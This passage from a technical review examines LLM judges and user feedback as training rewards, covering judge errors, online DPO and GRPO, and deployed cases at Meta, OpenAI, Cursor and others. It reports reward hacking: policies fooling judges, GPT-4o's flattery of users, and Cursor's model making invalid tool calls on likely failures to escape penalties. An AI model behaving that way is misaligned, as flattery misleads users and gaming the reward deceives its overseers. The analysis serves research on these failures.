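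Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback works but the grader fails to detect the improvement. To show this, they needed answers with known errors. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash wrote four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000. It also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error, telling the model how to fix it. For comparison, the researchers collected 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

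A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every flawed answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Unlike the answers written from scratch in the earlier work, both revisions started from the flawed answer, so the only difference was whether the model saw the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the complaint to check whether each revision had fixed the fault. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

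| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| Planted faults fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% |
| Real faults fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Real faults fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the only revision that fixed a planted fault | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Judge preferred the only revision that fixed a real fault | 34% | 54% |

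(The paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for the small model's planted faults.)

Across all real cases, including those where both revisions worked, the judge preferred the revision the large model wrote without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one it wrote with feedback 32.5% of the time. Anyone looking only at these verdicts would conclude that the feedback made the answers worse.

### Why the judge misses the fix

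Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation is that a model is bad at judging answers it couldn't have fixed itself. If Gemini can't find an error when asked to improve an answer, it probably won't notice that one revision still contains the error. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions, using only cases where the revision made with feedback was the correct choice. Gemini was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% on questions where it had needed the feedback.

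This also explains why the judge did better on the small model's revisions. Many faults that Qwen3-8B couldn't fix were easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro to see. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, its accuracy was 67.6%, about 13 points lower than Gemini's.

Another of their results suggests that the judge's ability isn't the only problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared o3's original answers with the versions containing planted errors, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. It could usually see the fault when nothing else differed. The difficulty arose when the two revisions also differed in structure, tone and detail. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the judge may have rewarded the polish. (The 96.6% covers all the questions, so accuracy on the hardest ones could be lower.)

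Another experiment also fits this second explanation. The researchers took revisions that had failed to fix the fault and had the large model revise them again, both with and without the complaint. In the 123 cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the fault, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time.

One weakness in the evidence is the automatic check for whether a fault was fixed. It agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real chats (0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes in real chats may be correct verdicts.

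Even a check that is rarely wrong can mislabel a large share of a small subset. Without feedback, the large model fixed about 1,726 of the 2,000 planted errors (86.3%). If the check wrongly failed just 3% of those fixes, as many as 52 of the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback seemed to work could be false. In those cases, both revisions would have fixed the error, so the judge would have had no reason to prefer the one with feedback.

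The comparisons between revisions also have no human baseline, because the annotators found the answers too long and technical to compare reliably. Nobody knows how often people would have chosen the revision that fixed the fault. The reply also tested an LLM judge, while Liu, Zhang and Choi used a scalar model, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but doesn't prove that it caused the earlier result.

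### Showing the judge the complaint

For teams that build preference pairs, the practical lesson is to show the judge what the user complained about. The best direct evidence is how much the guided answers' win rates rose once Liu, Zhang and Choi's grader could see the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't repeat their comparisons with the complaint visible, but their check for fixed faults did use it and was reliable on planted errors. A team could adapt that check as follows:

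1. Show the judge the conversation, the complaint and one answer at a time. Ask whether the answer fixes the fault and whether it introduces a new one.
2. If only one answer passes, mark it as preferred.
3. If both pass, compare them in both orders and drop the pair if the verdicts disagree.
4. If neither passes, drop the pair.

Having the rewriter change only what is needed to address the complaint should also help. The comparison would then resemble the one between o3's answers and their corrupted versions, where the judge was almost always right, and length or formatting would be less likely to decide the verdict.

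This procedure relies on the complaint being correct. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges a deliberately false solution, and they sometimes awarded almost no marks to correct student answers that differed from it. A confident but mistaken user could mislead a judge in the same way, so the complaint should first pass the checks for undeserved ratings.

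A judge could also make the opposite mistake and reject a user's valid correction because the judge makes the same error as the response. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignored a reference answer that contradicted the answer they would have given. Having the judge solve the problem first doesn't prevent this. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a judge that gets the problem wrong then penalises correct answers for disagreeing with its own.

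A bare thumbs-down helps the rewriter much less than a complaint does. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested telling the rewriter only that the answer was wrong. This raised the share of planted faults fixed by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one, compared with 9 and 32 points (by the paper's tables) when the complaint explained the fix. A product that asks users what was wrong after a thumbs-down would therefore collect much more useful data, if enough of them answer.

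## Training a model on the judge's verdicts

A judge can also grade the policy's answers directly while the policy trains. Its verdicts become either preference pairs for DPO or scores for GRPO. With either method, the judge that does best on a fixed test set may not train the best policy, so a team can't choose a judge by its test score alone.

### Pairs for online DPO

Ordinary DPO trains on a stored set of pairs, while online DPO makes new ones throughout training. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. The loss has the same form as before:

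loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) )

where y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The difference is that both answers come from the current policy. Training therefore addresses the policy's present faults, but the judge has to grade answers that look less and less like the ones it learned from.

Raychev and colleagues use this method and drop any pair on which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers.

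They also derive the effect of a wrong verdict. Let Δ be the first log-ratio in the loss minus the second, where y⁺ is the truly better answer. Swapping the two answers changes the gradient by β times the gradient of Δ, so the effect of an error depends on which two answers the judge confused. Here too, errors that all favour the same feature, such as a dramatic opening, do the most harm because they all push the policy in the same direction.

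### Scores for GRPO

GRPO needs a numerical score for each answer. When the judge compares answers, the policy usually writes a baseline answer by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares each sampled answer with this baseline, and the score is the probability the judge gives to the letter labeling the sampled answer.

This works poorly with a reasoning judge because its verdict probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1. *RRC* measured these probabilities in a judge that grades one answer at a time. The probability of a positive grade was below 0.1 for 42% of answers, above 0.9 for 46%, and in between for the remaining 12%.

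If four answers, from best to worst, get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, their GRPO advantages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, so training discourages the worst answer but barely distinguishes the other three. GRPO can also exaggerate small differences. If the probabilities are 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996, dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation turns differences in the third decimal place, which may be noise, into advantages ranging from 1.34 to −1.34.

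*RRC* replaces the probabilities with counts of wins and has two versions. In the first, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. The four answers in the first example would win three, two, one and no comparisons, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In the second version, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of anchor answers from a reference model, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats.

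Comparing every pair can produce contradictions. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 8–0, B to C by 7–1, and C to A by 5–3. Each answer then has one win, so the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal. *RRC* resolves this by accepting the most decisive results first. The first two results imply that A beats C, so the method discards the 5–3 result, which leaves A with two wins, B with one and C with none.

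The paper tested these rewards on an 8B Llama policy that reasons before it answers. The scalar model and the judge, also 8B, learned from the same 40,500 preference labels, but the judge also had the annotators' written explanations.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
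| Judge's verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

With verdict probabilities, the judge was hardly better than the scalar model, and it was worse on two of the three tests. With win counts, it was clearly better on all three. LLM judges grade AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, so a policy could do well on them by matching the judges' preferences, but MATH-500 answers are either right or wrong.

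Counting wins takes more judgments, which alone could explain the improvement. To check this, the paper gave the probability method the same number of judgments, using a 3B judge. On AlpacaEval 2, averaging the probabilities scored 30.1 and majority voting scored 32.8, while counting wins scored 36.4 within the group and 35.8 against anchors. How the reward uses the comparisons therefore matters more than their number.

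The paper presents anchors as the version that needs less compute, but that depends on the size of the group. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the answers with each other takes 28. With 64 answers, the same anchors take 512 comparisons instead of 2,016. Fixed anchors can also become too easy to beat. Once every answer in a group beats all of them, the rewards are equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

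### The more accurate judge trained the worse policy

Raychev and colleagues used creative writing, where no program can check the answer, to test whether accurate judges train good policies. They used their 32B judge, trained on Reddit votes, as the reference and trained smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on its labels. At each size, they fine-tuned an answer-only judge on the verdicts and trained a reasoning judge with GRPO.

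The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size. The researchers used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO for about 460 steps. Every ten steps, they saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The reference judge compared these stories, and the researchers used the results to give each snapshot of the policy an Elo rating.

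The table gives the peak rating with the answer-only judge minus the peak with the reasoning judge.

| Policy | Judge | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
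| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Training on the answer-only judge's verdicts produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The mean difference is 126 points, so the higher-rated policy should win about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the ratings. Each policy was trained only once, and a second run could give a different result.

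Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the reference judge's rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two judges' ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared. A team watching only the training judge would have thought the policy was still improving.

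More training can also make a judge worse for training policies. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its own training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 produced a better policy than the version from step 300, even though it agreed with the reference judge on fewer test pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

Larger judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Averaged over the five best snapshots of each run, a 4B policy's score was 1,467 with a 4B answer-only judge, 1,513 with an 8B one and 1,630 with a 14B one. The trend was less consistent with reasoning judges, where the policy scored 1,488 with the 8B judge but only 1,437 with the 14B one.

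A weaker drift penalty also helped. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100, though not at every step. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point therefore hurt performance on balance, at least over runs of this length.

A 4B policy trained on a 4B answer-only judge's verdicts earned high ratings at its peak, but 94% of its stories at that point had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition, because it only shows across prompts.

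### How far to trust the result

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, since one learned by imitating verdicts and the other through GRPO. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training.

The reference judge may also introduce bias, because it is an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the others. If answer-only judges share preferences that readers don't have, the reference judge would overrate the policies trained on their verdicts.

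A small check with another model gives some reason to suspect this. Qwen3-235B compared stories from the peak snapshots of the two kinds of policy and preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, but the ratings predict about 60 wins, or 75%. Half the comparisons came from the setting with a 135-point difference and half from the one with a 269-point difference. The top of the 95% interval around the observed result is only 63%, so the second judge's verdicts show at most a much smaller advantage. That judge also belongs to the Qwen3 family and gave only a verdict, and no people rated the stories.

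### A study with the opposite result

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies trained with reasoning judges were rated higher than those trained with non-reasoning judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, as the reference judge to label answers to general requests. They trained Qwen3 judges on these labels, then used the judges' scores, from 0 to 9, to train three policies with GRPO.

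Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's rationales and then had reinforcement learning, while others had only reinforcement learning. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge, corrected for chance and multiplied by 100, and the results of training policies with it.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
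| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Fell in the end |
| Answer-only with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Fell in the end |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, imitation first, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, imitation first, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement score barely predicted the outcome of training here. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement failed. In every case, the judge used in training gave the policy nearly top marks by the end. Larger answer-only judges only delayed the decline, and a drift penalty didn't prevent it.

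The rising scores aren't good news either, because the policies earned them largely with text that fooled the judges rather than with better answers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the creative writing study were trained with reinforcement learning but without imitation, and judges trained that way failed in both studies. In both, the judges that did well also resembled the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only reference judge and found that answer-only judges trained better policies. Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that reasons, and the successful judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. A judge that shares the reference judge's errors will train policies that the reference judge overrates, so neither study settles which kind of judge trains policies that people would prefer.

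### When the judge's reasons are wrong

Some of these failures may happen because a judge can reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. For example, it might favour the answer with bullet points, and a policy can learn to exploit that shortcut.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, for example, they scored 74.1% and 74.7%. The study then used each judge to train the same 8B policy. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, code and general requests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B did so for 59%.

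They then correlated the judges' scores on three benchmarks with the results of the policies trained with those judges. The correlation was only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. It was 0.92 to 0.96 for a stricter measure that counts a verdict as correct only if its rationale also matches a reference rationale, usually one written by Gemini 3 Pro.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores on HelpSteer3 give a correlation of 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to most of these judges, but it did not show that training on RRM-32B's verdicts would ruin the policy.

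Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better reasons from a judge lead to better policies in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They trained one judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. The second judge received little reward for a correct verdict unless its reasons matched those people had given. Training on verdicts alone made the first judge's reasons worse. It praised one answer without comparing it to the other in 62% of its reasons, up from 18%.

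The judge that was also trained on reasons produced a better policy. That policy scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena Hard v2, a benchmark graded by an LLM judge, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the other judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the judge with better reasons was also more accurate, so the reasons may not explain all of the improvement.

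### What an accuracy test leaves out

A judge can also score well because the test doesn't measure what the judge is bad at. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, trained AI agents to send messages without leaking private details or leaving out what the recipient needs. Their trained judges predicted people's preferences with 77–83% accuracy, but had learned from labels for leaks and overall preference, not from the sparser labels for omissions. The agents trained with these judges leaked less, partly by withholding more, and left out relevant information in about 60% of messages.

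An untrained judge whose prompt included people's comments on two earlier answers to the same request did better than the trained judge. For one 4B policy, the share of messages with neither fault rose from 19.1% to 32.6% with the untrained judge and to 26.1% with the trained one. The untrained judge also did better for the other two policies. The judges that measured these results were given the same sort of comments, which may have favoured the untrained judge. Without the comments, the untrained judge made the policies worse.

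A team with user feedback could do the same during GRPO. When the policy writes new answers to a prompt that once drew a justified complaint, the team could show the judge the old answer and the complaint.

A judge's accuracy on stored answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy later in training. Suppose a judge always prefers a story with a certain opening line and is otherwise always right. When only one of two stories has that line, the judge is right half the time, by chance.

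| Stories with the opening line | Pairs where only one has it | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 94% | 11% | 94% |

The judge looks very accurate before training, when few stories have the line. Its accuracy falls as the policy learns to use the line, then recovers once nearly every story has it, because the judge then has few chances to make mistakes. Testing the judge only at the start and end of training would miss the problem.

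### Choosing a judge by trial runs

The best test of a judge is to train a policy with it. A team can compare several judges, including earlier checkpoints of the same judge, by training a policy with each one from the same starting policy, with the same prompts and settings. A large judge that answers without reasoning is worth including because it may cost less to run than a smaller judge that reasons.

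The trials have to be long enough for problems to appear. With a 4B reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and their 4B policy at about step 320. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the biggest changes came after 700 to 1,000 steps, and a 1,200-step run occupied 64 GPUs for about 120 hours, with half of the GPUs running the reasoning judge. Few teams have the compute for many trials of that size, so a practical compromise is to rule out the worst candidates with short runs and keep monitoring the selected candidate during full training.

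A team needs a separate judge to monitor training, because the training judge's scores rise whether or not the policy improves. This second judge should come from a different model family and should not have supplied the training judge's labels. People should also compare some of the answers. The margin of error on a win rate is about 11 percentage points with 80 comparisons and about 5 with 400.

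The team should save the policy regularly, stop when the reference's ratings have clearly started to fall, and return to the highest-rated snapshot. The highest of dozens of ratings is likely to be partly luck, so the team should compare that snapshot again on prompts not used to choose it. Someone should also read its answers to many different prompts side by side, which would reveal a shared opening line within minutes.

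## Results and failures in deployed products

A few companies have trained chatbots on users' reactions and published the results of deploying them. At Meta, training on predicted reactions increased those reactions but also made a chatbot say goodbye at the wrong moments. At OpenAI, a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped produce an update so flattering that the company withdrew it. *Quark Medical Alignment* reports better results with feedback that a judge had cleaned, but it omits the details needed to tell whether the judge caused the improvement.

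### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a scalar model to predict these hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so they built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, whether or not the user disliked it. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

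They then used the predictor, along with scalar reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70B Llama 3 model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the best score. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts varied. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
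|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts per reply | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is clearly real, with a 95% interval of 19% to 37%. The moderate version's 9.7% rise could be chance. Its interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

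Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness scores as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores can be interpreted. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Users' heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to help only with tone and style.

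The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version answered each message with another goodbye.

The goodbyes can't explain much of the rise in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2.1 more replies per hundred. If each of those replies became twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2%, compared with the 28% observed. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. Meta could have removed every unnecessary goodbye and kept nearly all the extra hearts, but any other changes from the training would also have remained.

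### A misquoted correlation

Before training on the predictor, Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged its scores for each version's answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when those versions went live.

*Quark Medical Alignment* mistakenly cites 0.95 as the correlation between user signals and long-term retention. It is the correlation between predicted and actual hearts. The evidence on retention is separate and much weaker. In a regression, users whose ratio of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

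Ten points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The aggressive version raised that rate by 0.028 points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02% under the same regression. Even this estimate assumes that hearts cause people to stay, but people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

The 0.95 also comes from versions that nobody had trained to earn hearts. Once training targeted the predictor, it somewhat overestimated the increase in hearts. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts actually rose by 9.7% and 28%. It still ranked the three versions correctly, so a team could use it to forecast hearts, but its scores would not have revealed the goodbyes.

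### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of an update that made a deployed model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour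 agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.24. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.02. The thumbs reward has the same bias in both cases, but it changes which answer training reinforces only in the second.

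OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or a version of the update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Its explanation is an early assessment, and OpenAI says memory may have contributed in some cases.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the model's flattery. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. The live test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it favored the same agreeableness that training had rewarded. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users' reactions were positive. OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems of this kind even when live tests look good.

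OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

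### CharacterFlywheel's version 12

Training can also over-optimize a reward that doesn't include clicks. In November 2024, the Meta team behind CharacterFlywheel released version 12 of its model for user-created characters. On prompts from real users, the team's reward model rated version 12's replies better than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any release. Nie and colleagues report that engagement depth, which measures how much people use the product if they use it at all, fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points) in a live test. Engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people use it, barely changed.

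The reward model, which was trained on annotators' comparisons, gave very different results on prompts from internal testers, where version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model on user traffic. They set a limit of 65% for later win rates, with 60% as the ideal, although another passage in the paper gives the limit as 70%.

Their own results don't support a strict limit of 65%.

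| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and did well. A large gap between the results on the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning sign than a result above 65%. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others. But there was only one failure, so either rule could be wrong.

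The failure was also one reason the team used its thumbs predictors only to help select training examples. Selection limits the predictors' influence but isn't safe in itself. The heart experiment also selected the best of several answers, and after roughly 10,000 training steps the model still produced the goodbyes.

### Quark's test of cleaned feedback

Quark's system had a judge filter the ratings, built preference pairs from them and trained a scalar reward model on the pairs. *Quark Medical Alignment* first tests this reward offline. It compares a baseline, a policy trained with the system's other rewards, and a policy trained with those rewards plus the one from user feedback.

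| | Honesty | Relevance | Comprehensiveness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.165 | 425 |
| Other rewards | 0.830 | 0.935 | 0.225 | 573 |
| Other rewards + user feedback | 0.779 | 0.940 | 0.206 | 412 |

The paper emphasises that the last policy beats the baseline, but its honesty score is only 0.009 higher and its relevance score is the same. A more useful comparison is with the policy that had no feedback reward, which scored 0.830 for honesty. Adding the feedback reward removed most of the gain over the baseline. This resembles OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, in which a reward based on user feedback diluted an important existing reward. The paper gives no sample size for these scores, so the drop could be partly noise.

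The feedback reward made answers 28% shorter. The liked answers in the team's pairs were the longer ones, so balancing the pairs by length seems to have worked.

The live test had more encouraging results.

| | Baseline | Experimental group |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 63.96% | 70.18% |
| Users rephrasing their question | 28.11% | 28.11% |
| Users who rated an answer | 1.33% | 1.41% |
| Positive share of ratings | 57.14% | 58.46% |

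The paper doesn't report the number of users, the dates or any significance tests. The rise in completion rate is large enough that a few hundred observations per group would make chance an unlikely explanation. The rise in positive ratings is much smaller. For it to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, about 11,000 people in each group would need to have rated an answer. At these response rates, that means about 800,000 users per group, which a large product could reach.

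It is also unclear what the completion rate measures, though the paper treats it as a proxy for retention. If it reflects how often people reach the end of an answer, shorter answers would raise it without being any better. How much this matters depends on the live baseline, which the paper doesn't describe. The new answers were only 3% shorter if that was the offline baseline, but 28% shorter if it was the policy without the feedback reward.

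Users rephrased their questions as often as before. People often rephrase when the first answer didn't help, so this is some evidence against a large improvement in usefulness. One would expect a higher share of positive ratings whether the chatbot had become better or just more pleasing.

Even if every improvement is real, the test doesn't measure the judge's own contribution, because the experimental group may have received several new rewards at once. To measure it, Quark would have needed another group whose policy was trained on the same ratings without the judge's filtering.

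### Would a judge have prevented the failures?

Training on heart ratings encouraged the model to say goodbye in conversations that weren't ending. Filtering out undeserved ratings would probably not have fixed most of this problem, because a heart on a friendly farewell at the end of a conversation is often deserved.

Building preference pairs could have helped more. If a user types gibberish, a judge should prefer a reply that asks what the user meant over one that says goodbye. The reward model would then have examples in which a goodbye is the rejected reply. This works only if the pairs include such cases, and pairs built from hearts on real farewells mostly wouldn't.

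Meta's heart predictor penalised some correct refusals, so the researchers tried filtering its training data with a small safety classifier. This barely reduced the bias, and they went back to relying on the separate safety reward. A reasoning judge might have found more of the bad examples. Han and colleagues list reasoning and cleaner training data among the ways to improve their predictor, but they didn't test either.

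Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges favour flattery even more than people do, which makes it harder to filter. None of the six headings in Quark's judge covers it. A judge prompted to check for flattery might have removed some misleading thumbs-ups before the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much weight to give the remaining ratings.

Cleaning the click data could not have prevented Version 12's failure, because clicks didn't cause it. Better training data might have made the reward model harder to exploit, but the policy would still have been trained on an approximate reward.

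A policy can use a stylistic feature more often during training even when that feature is removed from the reward model's input. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model may also have given higher scores to cheerful replies, which tend to contain emojis. In either case, the fix has to go beyond hiding the feature from the reward model.

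Discarding data can also create a new way to cheat. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. (The model was also 10.3% faster, which may have helped.)

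Cursor's system originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. The team fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

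A filter that drops dislikes has a similar weakness if the team repeatedly collects ratings, filters them and retrains. Users will dislike answers with faults that the judge misses, but the filter will discard those dislikes as undeserved. The training data then provides no signal against such faults, and they may become more common. Having people review a random sample of the discarded ratings would help the team notice this.

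### Limiting what a pleasing answer can earn

Another approach is to stop a high score for pleasing users from making up for a failure elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use a related design in the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. LLM judges and fixed rules grade each answer on many criteria, and the reward is

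R = B × U

where U is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as usefulness and concision, and B combines the scores for basic requirements such as factual grounding. With m basic requirements scored s₁ to s_m, each between 0 and 1,

B = [ (s₁ + 0.01)/1.01 × … × (s_m + 0.01)/1.01 ]^(1/m).

If an answer meets every basic requirement, B is 1 and the answer receives all of U. If there are three requirements and the answer completely fails one, B is 0.21, so even a delightful answer receives only about a fifth of U. But the penalty for one failure shrinks as a team adds requirements. With ten requirements, one complete failure leaves B at 0.63.

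RedNote tested the resulting model on 10% of its traffic. The rate of "valid consumption", which reflects whether people spent time reading the answer, was 1.03% higher than with a model that had only been fine-tuned, and the share of people who searched again was 2.81% lower. Both differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that rewards from LLM judges can improve a real product, but the judges were calibrated against experts' ratings and didn't interpret users' clicks. The live test also didn't include a model trained with an ordinary scalar reward.

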